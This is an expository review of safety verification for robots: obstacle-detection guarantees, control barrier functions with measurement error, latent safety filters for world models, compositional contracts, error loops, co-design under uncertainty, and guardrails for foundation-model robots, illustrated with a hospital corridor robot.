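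- Enough laser light must return to the scanner, which may not happen with glass or very dark surfaces.
- The obstacle must be wide enough for a laser to hit it. At 75 m, this means about 17 cm for the scanner on Waymo's cars.
- At least one laser must hit the ground in front of the obstacle. Waymo's roof scanner first hits the ground 6.7 m away, so a car needs other scanners for anything closer.
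- The obstacle must be stationary or moving away.

Bansal and colleagues extend the detection condition to sloping ground, raised or tilted obstacles and sensor noise. Their proof covers only the step that separates obstacles from the ground. It doesn't show that Depth Clustering's later steps, which remove false alarms, keep every real obstacle.

Bansal and colleagues tested the whole program on 16 randomly chosen clear-weather scenes from Waymo's public recordings. Of the labelled obstacles, 7,565 posed a risk of collision, and an automatic check counted 7,402 of these as detected. The researchers inspected the other 163 by eye. They attributed 153 to labels that were larger than the obstacle or in the wrong place, and 10 to a single vehicle that the program had split in two, and concluded that the program had missed nothing. If these were independent trials, that result would put the miss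 rate below about 1 in 2,500 with 95% confidence, but the evidence is weaker than this because the recordings show the same vehicles in successive frames.

They also ran 2,400 simulations with a stationary vehicle in the car's path. In a third of them, they deleted the vehicle from the learned detector's output. At starting speeds below the limit, the outcomes matched those of a car that braked from the first moment. Above the limit, the car with the faulty detector crashed more often than the one that braked immediately. These results support the speed calculation well, but the simulated roads had no fog or glass, which would break its assumptions.

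### A margin for measurement error

A robot may detect an obstacle or a wall and still misjudge its distance by a few centimetres. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, add a margin for this error to the barrier condition. In the robot's true state x, the ordinary condition is

p(x) + q(x)u ≥ −c(x).

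Here p is the rate at which the safety function h changes without any command, q is the effect of the command u, and c is the fastest permitted fall. The robot knows only an estimate x̂, which is within ε of the true state. Each of the three functions can therefore differ from its value at x̂ by at most ε times its steepest slope, written L. Subtracting the largest possible effect gives

p(x̂) + q(x̂)u − ε(L_p + L_c + L_q‖u‖) ≥ −c(x̂).

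If every command meets this condition, and the controller responds smoothly to the readings, the true state stays in the safe set.

In the earlier wall example, the corridor robot had to stay at least 20 cm from the wall, and h could fall by at most 0.5h per second. At 60 cm away, it could therefore approach at up to 20 cm/s. If its position estimate may be off by up to 10 cm, the new condition lowers that speed limit by 0.5 × 10 = 5 cm/s, to 15 cm/s. The robot stops approaching at an estimated 30 cm from the wall, so its true distance is never less than 20 cm.

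The term with ‖u‖ matters when the effect of a command depends on the state. For example, a robot that drives forward approaches the wall at its speed times the sine of its heading angle. A heading error of 0.05 radians (about 3°) can make the approach speed wrong by 10 cm/s at 2 m/s but only 5 cm/s at 1 m/s, so the robot needs a larger margin when it drives faster.

Sometimes no command satisfies the condition. If the robot's estimated heading is 0.03 radians away from the wall, its true heading could still be 0.02 radians towards it, so driving forward might bring the robot closer. Dean and colleagues note that designers often let the software break the condition at a high penalty, so that it always finds a command. The guarantee does not apply when the software breaks the condition.

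Dean and colleagues tested their method on a simulated Segway. Their theorem assumes that each measurement corresponds to exactly one state, which excludes cases where different states look the same to the sensors. If one camera image could come from two positions 1 m apart, any single position estimate would be off by at least 50 cm for one of them. A safety margin that large might be practical only in a wide corridor.

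### Error bounds for each region

The bound ε can vary with the measurement. For example, a perception contract bounds a learned component's estimation error separately for each region, provided that stated conditions hold, such as daytime lighting.

Imagine that a neural network estimates the distance to obstacles from the corridor robot's camera. The error is at most 5 cm, except along 5 m beside a window, where sunlight raises it to as much as 30 cm. If the robot can see 1.6 m ahead and brakes at 1.2 m/s² after a 0.3 s delay, it can travel at 1.44 m/s beside the window and 1.60 m/s elsewhere. It covers the 30 m corridor in about 19.1 s. If it assumed an error of up to 30 cm everywhere, it would need 20.8 s.

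With the contract, one engineer can prove that the robot is safe for every estimate the contract allows, while another tests whether the network meets the contract. After retraining the network, the hospital has to repeat only the tests. But tests on a sample of images give only a probabilistic guarantee. The robot also has only an estimate of its own position, so it must start using the larger bound before it might have reached the window.

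Underestimating the distance to an obstacle doesn't need a limit, because it only makes the robot brake early. In their test on Waymo's recordings, Bansal and colleagues limited only overestimates of distance, to 10 cm plus 5% of the true distance. At 20 m, this permits an error of 1.1 m, so a car that relied on such a detector would have to start braking 1.1 m earlier.

### Hazards that a learned model leaves out

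A hazard that is visible in the camera image may be missing from a learned world model's latent. Wang and colleagues point out that a latent can contain enough information for a task but not enough for safety. For example, a thin tube between a patient and a drip stand covers only a few pixels and does not affect the corridor robot's motion until the robot touches it. An encoder trained to predict the robot's motion could ignore the tube and lose almost no accuracy.

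Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) measure the effect of such omissions in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*. They cite Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), who showed that a safety filter fails when the latent lacks the information that safety depends on. The filter makes the same decision in any two situations that have the same latent and proposed action. This applies to a classifier, a barrier function or a monitor of prediction errors such as Cao and Bansal's, as long as the latent is its only information about the situation.

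A proof can sometimes allow for the lost information with a margin. Suppose the latent is the same whether the corridor robot is 30 or 45 cm from the wall. A proof worked out for 45 cm would then have to subtract 15 cm. But calculating this margin requires knowing the robot's true state, and engineers may have only recordings of what the robot did and whether it ended safely.

Mootz and colleagues therefore use a measure that needs only these recordings. They call it the overlap. First, they group similar latents and similar actions into cells. Then they count the safe actions that share a cell with at least one unsafe action, and divide by the total number of safe actions. Here is a small example:

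| Cell | Safe actions | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0 |
| B | 30 | 1 |
| C | 10 | 9 |

Cells B and C contain 40 of the 100 safe actions, so the overlap is 40%.

Mootz and colleagues prove a minimum share of safe actions that a filter with one decision per cell must refuse if it accepts none of the recorded unsafe ones. Such a filter must refuse every cell that contains a recorded unsafe action, along with all the safe actions in that cell. A filter that refuses only those cells refuses exactly that minimum.

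The overlap measure is sensitive to single events. One unsafe action in cell B makes the filter refuse 30 safe ones. If the filter were allowed to miss that action, its refusals would drop from 40% to 10%. The overlap also depends on the size of the cells, since larger cells are more likely to mix safe and unsafe actions. The overlap is therefore more useful for comparing latents than as an absolute figure.

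### The maze experiment

In Mootz and colleagues' simulation, a planner pushed a ball through a U-shaped maze, with a block in one of seven places in each episode. The encoders received 64-by-64-pixel camera images and the ball's measured position and velocity, but only the images showed the block. Each action was five pushes. An action counted as unsafe if the ball touched a wall or the block during the pushes or while braking afterwards. When the filter refused an action, the ball braked instead.

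Mootz and colleagues compared three designs:

- Planner's latent: they trained the world model without safety labels, left it unchanged and trained a classifier on its latent.
- Jointly trained latent: they added the prediction of safety labels to the world model's own training.
- Separate safety encoder: they left the world model unchanged and trained a second encoder on the safety labels alone. Its latent had 20 numbers, compared with 192 in the other two designs.

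The training, calibration and test data came from 3,000 episodes of random actions, about 17% of them unsafe. Mootz and colleagues used conformal calibration to set each filter's threshold so that a new unsafe action would pass at most 2% of the time. The filters did not decide cell by cell, because their classifiers used the full latent and action. The results on recorded actions were:

| Design | Overlap | Unsafe actions accepted | Safe actions refused |
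|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's latent | 96–97% | 1.8% | 30% |
| Jointly trained latent | 94–96% | 2.1% | 32% |
| Separate safety encoder | 44–46% | 2.1% | 16% |

At about the same miss rate, the filter with the separate encoder refused half as many safe actions. This design could be identified as the best before any filter was built, because its overlap was the lowest. That was true with 50, 100 or 200 groups of latents, although the values changed. With 200 groups, its overlap was 37%, while the others had between 78% and 86%. The overlap was less useful for comparing the other two designs. The jointly trained latent had a slightly lower overlap than the planner's latent, but its filter refused slightly more safe actions.

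The separate encoder's advantage also depended on how strict the filter was. With a permitted miss rate of 0.2%, its filter refused 28% of safe actions, while the other two refused 64% and 67%. At 20%, all three refused about 4%.

### Why the average hid the block

The 2% limit applies to all unsafe actions together, and most of them were probably collisions with walls. A filter can predict these from the ball's position and velocity, which every latent contained. For the actions that were unsafe only because of the block, the miss rates were very different:

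- 15.3% with the planner's latent
- 11.6% with the jointly trained latent
- 2.9% with the separate safety encoder

A miss rate of 15.3% for the block is compatible with an average of 1.8% only if the block caused at most about 12% of the unsafe actions. If it caused 10%, missing 15.3% of those would add 1.5 percentage points to the average, and the filter would be missing only 0.3% of the wall collisions. The calibration worked as intended, but it did not guarantee a low miss rate for the block.

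To check whether each latent contained the block, Mootz and colleagues created 600 pairs of scenes. The ball, the goal and the action were the same in both scenes of a pair, but the block was in a different place, so the action was safe in one and unsafe in the other. With the planner's latent, the filter made the same decision for both scenes in every pair, refusing the action in 484 pairs and accepting it in 116. So it accepted 19% of the unsafe actions and refused 81% of the safe ones. These two error rates add up to 100%, the lowest total that Wan and colleagues' theorem allows for situations that look the same.

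The filter correctly separated 10% of the pairs with the jointly trained latent and 86% with the separate encoder. The separate encoder did better because its latent changed much more when the block moved. Moving the block typically changed the planner's latent by about an 80,000th of the distance between two unrelated unsafe scenes, the jointly trained latent by about 1% of that distance, and the separate encoder's latent by 88%.

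The world model may have dropped the block because its training did not require keeping it. The encoder was rewarded for predicting its own next latent and for working out which actions had moved the ball, and the ball's position and velocity are enough for most of this. It is less clear why adding the safety labels helped so little. Mootz and colleagues trained only one model jointly, with one weighting of the safety labels, so a different weighting might have worked better.

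### From recorded actions to a working planner

Mootz and colleagues then ran the planner with each filter in 150 episodes. In 109 of them, the block did not cut the ball off from its goal. The table gives the goals reached and the episodes in which the ball got stuck as shares of those 109, and the collisions as shares of all 150:

| Filter | Reached the goal | Got stuck | Hit a wall | Hit the block |
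|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 0% | 37% | 11% |
| Uses the true positions | 74% | 22% | 3% | 0% |
| Planner's latent | 39% | 61% | 1% | 3% |
| Jointly trained latent | 32% | 68% | 0% | 1% |
| Separate safety encoder | 72% | 22% | 6% | 1% |

With the separate encoder, the ball reached as many goals as with no filter and had far fewer collisions. It still collided in 7% of episodes, compared with 4% and 1% for the other two latents. This may be partly because a ball that gets stuck can't collide with anything. An operator who cares only about collisions might prefer the filter on the jointly trained latent, although the ball missed two thirds of its goals with it.

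The comparison is also not perfectly even, because the separate encoder's filter used a different classifier in these runs than in the earlier test. This classifier rejected 19% of safe recorded actions, compared with 16% for the earlier one. The 2% limit doesn't formally cover these runs either, because the calibration used random actions rather than actions chosen by a planner. All the results come from one simulated maze and one world model, so they don't establish that a separate encoder is the best design for real robots.

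The paired scenes would be easy to recreate in a hospital. Staff could photograph the corridor with and without a tube between the drip stand and a patient, and engineers could check whether the filter's decision changes. If the tube is visible in the images but the decision stays the same, a separate encoder might help. If the tube is hidden from the camera, perhaps by a blanket, no encoder can recover it. The hospital would then need another sensor, or a rule that keeps the robot away from drip stands.

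## Do guarantees for the parts add up to one for the whole robot?

Engineers rarely verify a whole robot with one method. They may prove one module correct, test another on thousands of images and rely on a supplier's figures for a third. To combine these results, they write a contract for each module that states what it guarantees if its surroundings meet certain assumptions. The guarantees add up if other modules or the outside world meet all of these assumptions. They may not add up if two modules depend on each other or if errors grow as they pass round a loop.

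### How do two contracts fit together?

A contract is a pair (A, G) of an assumption A and a guarantee G. A module satisfies the contract if A implies G. When A is false, the contract requires nothing of the module.

Suppose the corridor robot's detector is guaranteed to report every obstacle within 2.3 m, assuming the lights are on. Its speed controller is guaranteed to stop the robot from 2 m/s before it hits a stationary obstacle, assuming the detector reports everything within 2.27 m and the brakes deliver at least 1.2 m/s². The detector's guarantee covers the controller's assumption about detection, so the two contracts combine into a guarantee that the robot stops in time if the lights are on and the brakes work as assumed. If the hospital switches to a detector with a 2 m guarantee, the robot can hit a box even when both modules satisfy their contracts.

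Pinto (2023), in *Analysis and Design of Uncertain Cyber-Physical Systems*, sets out a general test. A set of modules provides the system contract (A, G) if two conditions hold:

1. If A is true and every module satisfies its contract, then G is true.
2. For each module, A and the other modules' contracts together imply that module's assumption.

FaSTrack's separation of planner and tracking controller works in this way, with the tracking error bound as the tracker's guarantee.

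### An inspection rover with three modules

Cardoso, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Compositional Verification for Modular Robotic Systems*, wrote contracts for a rover that inspects targets on a grid while avoiding obstacles. Its navigation software has three modules in a row:

- Detection receives camera images and guarantees to report an obstacle wherever one exists. It also reports the rover's position.
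- Planner assumes that the reported obstacles are correct. It guarantees a set of plans that avoid them, each made up of neighbouring squares.
- Agent assumes that all these plans are free of obstacles, and guarantees to choose the shortest.

Their rule for joining two modules is:

if A₁ leads eventually to G₁, A₂ leads eventually to G₂, module 1's output is module 2's input, and G₁ implies A₂, then A₁ leads eventually to G₂.

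Applying the rule twice shows that if Detection receives valid input, Agent eventually returns the shortest path to the goal. A similar rule applies when a module uses only part of another module's output.

Cardoso and colleagues verified Planner and Agent with formal methods. They left Detection to testing, because it may contain a learned component that nobody can formally verify. The result for the whole chain therefore depends on a contract supported only by testing. If Detection misses a barrel, Planner can send the rover into it without violating its own contract.

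The wording of a contract also needs care. In Cardoso and colleagues' description, Detection guarantees to report every real obstacle, while Planner assumes that every reported obstacle is real. Taken literally, neither statement implies the other. An empty list of obstacles would satisfy Planner's assumption even if it missed ten real ones. To keep the rover safe, Planner has to assume that the list is complete.

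As with Benjumea and colleagues' rover, "eventually" sets no deadline, so the path may arrive after someone has moved a barrel onto it. The chain also ends with a plan, so engineers would need another contract for the wheels and the path-following controller to show that the rover avoids obstacles.

Software can check some contracts while the robot is running. *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* (2022) describes a tool that generates monitors from the guarantees in ROS modules' contracts, but not from their assumptions. Within a chain of modules this matters little, because each module's guarantee covers the next one's assumption. But no monitor checks assumptions about the outside world, such as good lighting. A guarantee to report every real obstacle is also hard to monitor, because the monitor would need its own way to find the obstacles.

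### What if each module relies on the other?

Suppose the corridor robot's speed limit is 1.5 m/s in this corridor and 2 m/s elsewhere, and it works out where it is from camera images that blur at high speed. Its modules have these contracts:

- Position: if the speed is at most 1.5 m/s, the position error is at most 10 cm.
- Speed: if the position error is at most 10 cm, the speed is at most 1.5 m/s.

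Both guarantees can fail even though each one supplies the other's assumption. For example, a robot moving at 2 m/s with a position error of 30 cm satisfies both contracts, because both assumptions are false. Pinto's second condition rules out this inference, because the position contract does not limit the error at 2 m/s and so does not by itself imply that the error is at most 10 cm.

One way to break the circle is to make one guarantee unconditional. If the motor software limits the speed to 1.5 m/s everywhere, the position module's assumption always holds, so the position error is always at most 10 cm. The robot then has to drive slowly elsewhere too.

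The other way is to order the guarantees in time. Suppose the robot starts at rest in a known place, and each module's guarantee for the next step depends only on the other module's behaviour in the current step. Both guarantees hold at the start. If they hold at one step, what each module assumes about the other is true, so both guarantees hold at the next step, and so on for the whole trip. This argument needs a real delay between the modules, because if each guarantee depended on the other at the same instant, neither could be established first.

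The argument also doesn't show that the robot will recover after an interruption. If a porter lifts the robot and puts it down a metre away, the error in its position estimate breaks the speed module's assumption. The robot may then speed up, its images may blur, and the position estimate may stay wrong. Both modules can keep satisfying their contracts indefinitely while the robot drives too fast in the wrong place.

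### Landing an unmanned aircraft

Pinto's example is an unmanned aircraft landing at a small airport. The system contract guarantees a safe landing, assuming that the weather in the approach area isn't severe and that the aircraft is on its final approach.

Pinto divides this task between a localisation module and a landing module. Localisation guarantees that its position error is within a limit with probability at least α. The landing module assumes the aircraft knows that a larger error has probability at most β. Localisation's guarantee satisfies this assumption if 1 − α ≤ β. For example, if the landing module tolerates larger errors in at most 1 in 1,000 landings, localisation must keep its error within the limit in at least 99.9% of landings. This argument isn't circular, because localisation's assumptions follow from the system contract alone.

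The landing module guarantees a safe landing even though its assumption allows some large errors. A real module could guarantee this only if it could handle those errors, perhaps by breaking off the approach. Otherwise its guarantee should also be probabilistic.

In the landing module's assumption, the aircraft "knows" something if it is true in every situation that the aircraft can't tell apart from the present one. Suppose localisation is accurate in 99.9% of landings when the receiver works and 90% when it has failed. If the aircraft can't tell whether the receiver has failed, it doesn't know that the 99.9% figure applies, even when the receiver works.

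Pinto then replaces the localisation module with several smaller ones. A satellite receiver on the aircraft is accurate only in uncluttered surroundings, while a ground station is accurate even in clutter, but only within a certain range of the airport. A radio link passes on the ground station's estimate, and another module selects which estimate to use. Pinto assumes the link and the selection are perfect.

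These contracts do not add up to a guarantee for the whole aircraft, because neither position estimate has a guarantee when the aircraft is beyond the ground station's range and in cluttered surroundings. Pinto adds a contract for the environment, which guarantees that the surroundings beyond the station's range are uncluttered. The set then passes the test, and nobody has to check the landing module again.

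Someone still has to make this extra contract true by restricting the approach routes or extending the station's range. But the analysis shows which assumption is missing before anyone builds the system. Pinto checked the example by hand and noted a lack of usable software for automating such checks.

### How do failure probabilities combine?

Suppose the corridor robot has five modules in a chain, and each breaks its contract on at most 0.1% of trips. The robot can fail only if at least one module breaks its contract, so the probability of failure is at most

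0.1% + 0.1% + 0.1% + 0.1% + 0.1% = 0.5%.

This holds however the failures depend on each other. Multiplying the five success rates gives 0.999⁵ = 99.501%, or a failure rate of 0.499%, but this calculation requires the modules to fail independently. With such small probabilities, assuming independence gains almost nothing. With larger ones it makes more difference:

| Failure rate of each module | All five always fail together | Failures are independent | No two ever fail together |
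|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.499% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 10% | 41% | 50% |

The last column is the sum, the highest possible failure rate. This calculation assumes the robot needs every module. When modules back each other up, a shared cause of failure makes the risk higher than if they failed independently, as with the paired detectors in an earlier section.

The sum counts broken contracts, not wrong outputs. If the detector misses a box and the planner then chooses a route through it, only the detector has broken its contract, because the planner was relying on a false assumption.

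Each 0.1% failure rate also has to apply to the inputs that the module will receive in the finished robot. A new detector may change the planner's inputs, and therefore its failure rate, even if the planner's assumption still holds.

The 0.5% does not have to be divided equally. The hospital could allow the learned detector 0.46% and each of the other four modules 0.01%. All five figures have to refer to the same unit, such as one trip, because risks also accumulate over time.

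### When do errors grow in a loop?

A module can satisfy its contract and still pass on a small error. The error passes through each later module once if the modules form a chain, but it can come back to the module where it started if they form a loop.

Many robots have such a loop between their position and their map. The corridor robot estimates its position by comparing scanner readings with the map, and uses that position to place new obstacles on the map. Suppose that each module adds up to 0.1 m of error of its own. The position module also passes on up to half of any map error, and the map module up to 80% of any position error. These two fractions, 0.5 and 0.8, are the gains:

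position error ≤ 0.1 + 0.5 × map error

map error ≤ 0.1 + 0.8 × position error.

Putting the second line into the first gives

position error ≤ 0.1 + 0.5 × (0.1 + 0.8 × position error) = 0.15 + 0.4 × position error.

Subtracting 0.4 times the position error from both sides leaves 0.6 × position error ≤ 0.15, so the position error is at most 0.25 m. The map error is then at most 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.3 m. Because of the loop, the limit on the position error is two and a half times the module's own error of 0.1 m.

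This works because the product of the gains, 0.4, is less than 1, so an error shrinks each time it goes round the loop. Control engineers call this the small-gain condition. If the position gain stays at 0.5 and the map gain changes, the limit on the position error rises steeply as the product approaches 1:

| Map gain | Product of the gains | Limit on the position error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.15 m |
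| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.25 m |
| 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.75 m |
| 1.9 | 0.95 | 3 m |
| 2 | 1 | none |

For overlapping loops, engineers write all the gains in a matrix and require its largest eigenvalue to be below 1.

The two limits also form a pair of contracts. If the map error is at most 0.3 m, the next position error is at most 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.25 m. If the position error is at most 0.25 m, the next map error is at most 0.3 m. The contracts are circular, but the time-order argument applies if both errors start within their limits.

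Unlike the earlier pair, these contracts also allow the robot to recover. Suppose a porter moves the robot so that its position error is 1.25 m, which is 1 m over the limit. After one trip round the loop the error is at most 0.4 m over, and after two trips at most 0.16 m over. But this requires the gains to hold for large errors too. If the scanner software matches the wrong doorway when the position is more than half a metre off, the gain at that distance could be far above 0.5, and the robot might never recover.

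A loop can also fail the small-gain condition and still work, because the condition depends only on the size of each error, not its direction. The corridor robot's steering fails because a constant sideways command moves the robot further and further from the centre line, so the gain from command to offset has no limit. The steering still works because each command pushes the robot back towards the centre line. Failing the condition therefore means only that this method can't provide a guarantee.

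### Would better knowledge change the answer?

Component figures are also uncertain when engineers choose what to build. *Uncertainty in Monotone Co-Design Problems* (Censi, 2016) presents a way to tell whether this uncertainty affects which designs are possible.

Censi describes each component by what it provides and what it needs. A battery, for example, provides stored energy and needs mass and money. The method requires the relation to be monotone, which means that asking more of a component never reduces what it needs. Designers can connect components in three ways:

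- In series, one component provides what another needs, as when a battery powers a motor.
- In parallel, two components work side by side without affecting each other.
- In a loop, a component's output affects its own requirements. A drone's motors have to lift the battery that powers them.

An uncertain component can be described by a best case, which needs the least, and a worst case, which needs the most. The true component lies somewhere between them. If a component needs more than expected, the components that supply it have to provide more and so need at least as much as before, which means the whole robot can't end up needing less. Censi proves that this holds for all three kinds of connection. Solving the design once with every best case and once with every worst case therefore gives lower and upper limits on what the real design needs. With eight uncertain components, this takes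 two calculations instead of the 256 needed to try every combination of best and worst cases.

Suppose the corridor robot needs 200 Wh for a shift, plus 10 Wh for every kilogram of battery it carries. The supplier states that the battery stores 100 Wh/kg, give or take 10%. If it stores ρ Wh/kg, the mass m has to satisfy

ρm = 200 + 10m, so m = 200 / (ρ − 10).

The best case, 110 Wh/kg, requires a 2 kg battery, and the worst case, 90 Wh/kg, requires 2.5 kg. Censi's method solves loops by repeating the calculation, here starting from a battery mass of zero. In the worst case, if the battery weighed nothing, the robot would need 200 Wh, which takes 2.22 kg of battery to supply. Carrying that battery raises the required mass to 2.47 kg, then 2.497 kg, and so on towards 2.5 kg. If each kilogram of battery took as much energy to carry as it stored, the mass would grow without limit and no battery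 would be large enough.

The two answers show whether it's worth measuring the battery more accurately:

- If the chassis can carry 3 kg, even the worst case is feasible. Better knowledge could save some weight, but the robot is feasible without it.
- If the chassis can carry only 1.5 kg, even the best case is infeasible. No measurement of this battery can help, so the hospital needs a different design or a shorter shift.
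- If the chassis can carry 2.2 kg, the answer depends on the battery. It has to store at least 101 Wh/kg, so the hospital only needs to find out whether it does.

Censi applied the method to a drone. His figures for eight kinds of battery came from Wikipedia, so he allowed for errors of 5%, 10% or 25% in their energy density, cost and number of charging cycles. With 10% uncertainty, a drone is feasible for flights of up to 1.35 hours even in the worst case, and for flights of 1.35 to 1.5 hours only in the best case. A designer who needs one hour can therefore use the Wikipedia figures, but one who needs 1.4 hours should check them first. The uncertain range of flight times was narrower with 5% uncertainty and wider with 25%.

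Better knowledge may not settle every case in the undecided range. The worst-case calculation assumes that everything is at its worst at once, which may never happen. The drone might be infeasible in that calculation but feasible under all real conditions.

The same bounds can save computing time. In another test, Censi rounded the motor power down for one calculation and up for the other, in steps ranging from 0.01 mW to 1 W. Larger steps needed fewer rounds of calculation and gave wider bounds, but the exact answer always lay within them. If both bounds lead to the same decision, the designer can stop there. However, Censi could not predict how wide the bounds would be before calculating them.

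### Does a feasible design make a safe robot?

Censi's test establishes whether someone can build a robot that meets a specification. It doesn't cover how the robot behaves in a corridor, but a similar comparison can work for some safety questions. With the corridor robot seeing 1.6 m ahead and braking at between 1.2 and 2 m/s², the stopping distances are:

| Speed | Worst case | Best case | Does it matter which floor it is on? |
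|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m/s | 1.39 m | 1.01 m | No, it stops in time on all of them |
| 1.8 m/s | 1.89 m | 1.35 m | Yes |
| 2.2 m/s | 2.68 m | 1.87 m | No, it can't stop in time on any of them |

Better knowledge of the floor affects safety only at speeds between 1.63 and 2 m/s. Below that range the robot is safe without that knowledge, and above it even the best floor does not make the robot safe.

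Among other conditions, this comparison requires the danger to always rise or always fall as the unknown quantity increases. That is true of braking but not of a sideways push, which needs a Hamilton-Jacobi calculation instead.

The range also has to contain the true value throughout the trip. If cooking oil reduces braking to 0.5 m/s², the robot may hit something even at 1.5 m/s. And the checks have to cover every failure that matters. The table covers only collisions with visible obstacles, so it doesn't show that any speed is safe near an open stairwell.

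The robot has to use a design or a speed that works for the true value, even if nobody knows that value in advance. Whether it can do so depends on when the design or speed is chosen, and this timing became a central question in later work on co-design.

### Choosing before or after the facts are known

*On Composable and Parametric Uncertainty in Systems Co-Design* (Huang, Furter and Zardini, 2025) extends Censi's framework from ranges to probability distributions. It also separates choices made before the uncertain values are known from choices made afterwards. In its delivery drone example, the manufacturer has to choose the type of battery in advance but can choose the motor after testing the parts.

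They drew 1,000 random sets of values for each combination of battery and payload. For light payloads, nickel-metal hydride batteries had the lowest average lifetime cost, but in some samples the cost was very high. A range shows only the lowest and highest costs, not how often such expensive cases occur. The costs for one payload also clustered around several values, even though each input's distribution had a single peak.

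Huang and Zardini (2026), in *Distributional Uncertainty and Adaptive Decision-Making in System Co-design*, show how best-case and worst-case solutions can mislead a designer. They varied the drone's component figures by 5% and solved the two cases separately. For a payload of 2.5 kg, the best-case solution used the lightest of three motors, while the worst case may require a heavier one. A manufacturer who had already committed to the lightest motor could end up with a drone that doesn't work. The worst-case design avoids this because it is sufficient even if every figure is at its worst, but it may be heavier or more expensive than necessary.

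Their example also shows how cautious a guarantee can become when it combines many components. The drone had 30 uncertain figures, each with a 90% chance of being within 5% of its stated value. If the figures are independent, the chance that all 30 are within their ranges is

0.9³⁰ ≈ 4.2%.

So the calculation guarantees only a 4.2% chance that the drone's cost lies between the two limits, but in simulation more than 90% of the costs fell between them. One figure outside its range usually makes little difference, particularly if it belongs to a battery the designer would not choose.

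To guarantee 90% for the whole drone, the ranges would have to widen, from 5% to about 9% each if the errors follow a normal distribution. Adding up the chances of a miss gives almost the same width without requiring independence. Huang and Zardini's way of combining confidence levels requires independence, but they point out that one shared cause, such as the air temperature, can affect several components at once. A designer should then include the temperature as a separate quantity that feeds into all of them.

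Their framework treats all probabilities alike, whether they come from variation between parts, the weather or a lack of data, but the source matters for safety. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a robot's brakes are too weak. If 1 in 100 robots leaves the factory with weak brakes, the hospital can find them by testing each robot once. If the brakes are weak on 1 day in 100, every robot needs a daily check. If the 1% comes from doubt about the design itself, either all the robots have weak brakes or none do.

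Huang and Zardini also describe decisions in several stages, where the designer observes something after each choice and uses it to make the next one. A robot can do the same during operation if it gets the information in time. Suppose the corridor robot's floor allows braking at 2 m/s² on half its trips and only 1.2 m/s² on the rest. If the robot always assumes 1.2 m/s², it takes 18.4 s to cover the 30 m. If it has the correct value before it enters, it takes 15 s on the trips with better braking and 18.4 s on the others, an average of 16.7 s. A brake test at the entrance saves time on average only if it takes less than 1.7 s, and the robot stays safe only if the test result holds for the rest of the corridor.

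## Do these methods carry over to robots run by foundation models?

Suppose the hospital replaces the corridor robot's planner with a foundation model, a large neural network pretrained on text, images and often recordings of robots. A nurse can now say "take this tea to Mr Khan and bring back the empty cup", and the model works out where to go and what to pick up. The stopping guarantee still holds, because its proof doesn't depend on how the planner makes its choices. The monitor still switches to the fallback when the robot is moving at 1.5 m/s with less than 1.70 m clear ahead.

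But the robot can now cause harm without hitting anyone. If two patients are named Khan and one is about to have surgery, bringing tea to the wrong one could be dangerous. The robot's speed and its distance from every wall may be the same as in a correct delivery.

### Hazards that depend on meaning

Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, divide robot safety into three kinds:

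- Action safety keeps the robot's movements within physical limits, such as a minimum distance from obstacles or a maximum force.
- Decision safety concerns whether an action makes sense in its context. A soft toy can go on a table but not on a hot stove.
- Human-centred safety concerns whether people find the robot predictable and understandable, and trust it to the right degree.

The methods in the earlier sections address action safety. They need a failure set, which for the corridor robot is the set of states where a distance is below a limit. No such formula exists for "tea for the wrong patient", and a list of forbidden deliveries would never be complete.

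Some hazards that depend on meaning can be expressed as distances to keep. Kim and colleagues describe a household robot carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. A fixed rule against hot objects near children would make the robot freeze while still holding the pan. They suggest that the robot keep 1 m away from the child, rather than the 0.3 m needed to avoid a collision, and put the pan down further away.

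The corridor robot could treat hot tea in the same way. In a corridor 2 m wide, a robot that takes up 0.5 m along one wall leaves 1.5 m free. If it must keep a clearance of 0.3 m, it can pass a child who stays within 1.2 m of the opposite wall. If the clearance is 1 m, the child has to stay within 0.5 m of that wall. A barrier function can enforce either clearance, but the robot first has to recognise that the tea is hot. If a lid hides the steam, hot and cold tea look the same to the camera, and no safety module can treat them differently without another sensor.

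A learned filter can miss even a visible hazard, as one sometimes did with the block in Mootz and colleagues' maze, and a drink that a patient shouldn't have is much harder to define than a block.

### Should safety be separate from the model?

Kim and colleagues argue that a robot needs two layers outside the foundation model. A monitoring layer estimates the risks in the robot's perception, plans and commands. An intervention layer uses those estimates in two gates. The decision gate can reject a plan and request another from the model or clarification from the user, and the action gate corrects motor commands. Everything sent to the motors must first pass through the intervention layer. Kim and colleagues call safety mechanisms built entirely into the model or confined to one layer "structurally insufficient" because they cannot ensure all three kinds of safety at once.

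The main alternative is to train the model to behave safely. Developers can reward it for responses that people prefer, train it to follow written principles, or make safety a goal from the first stage of training. Kim and colleagues accept that such methods can shift a model's behaviour substantially towards what users want. Training also has an advantage when a hazard depends on meaning. The planner already has to interpret the instruction and the scene, and it could use the same knowledge to take the surgery into account. A separate judge would need that knowledge as well, so it would probably be another foundation model.

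They object that when a trained model makes a mistake, nothing stops the mistake from reaching the motors. Mistakes are also more likely in situations unlike the training data.

Another option is a single learned guardrail that covers physical limits, meaning and people's intentions together. Kim and colleagues object that recordings of robots rarely include catastrophic failures, so the network has few examples of the cases that matter most. This is a good reason to write physical limits as explicit rules, but a weaker reason to split up the rest, because a separate learned judge of plans would have the same shortage of examples.

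They also reject using only one outside layer. A filter that enforces distances can't detect when handing someone a knife is dangerous, and a language model that reviews plans is too slow to prevent a collision.

### Are separate layers necessary?

These arguments show that each approach leaves a gap when used alone, but they don't rule out a combination, such as a model trained to make sensible decisions with an action gate between it and the motors. The claim of structural insufficiency doesn't apply to that robot, because its safety is neither built entirely into the model nor confined to one layer. To show that the robot also needs a decision gate, someone would have to measure how many bad plans that gate catches that training hasn't prevented. Kim and colleagues support their case with imagined scenarios like the hot pan and report no measurements.

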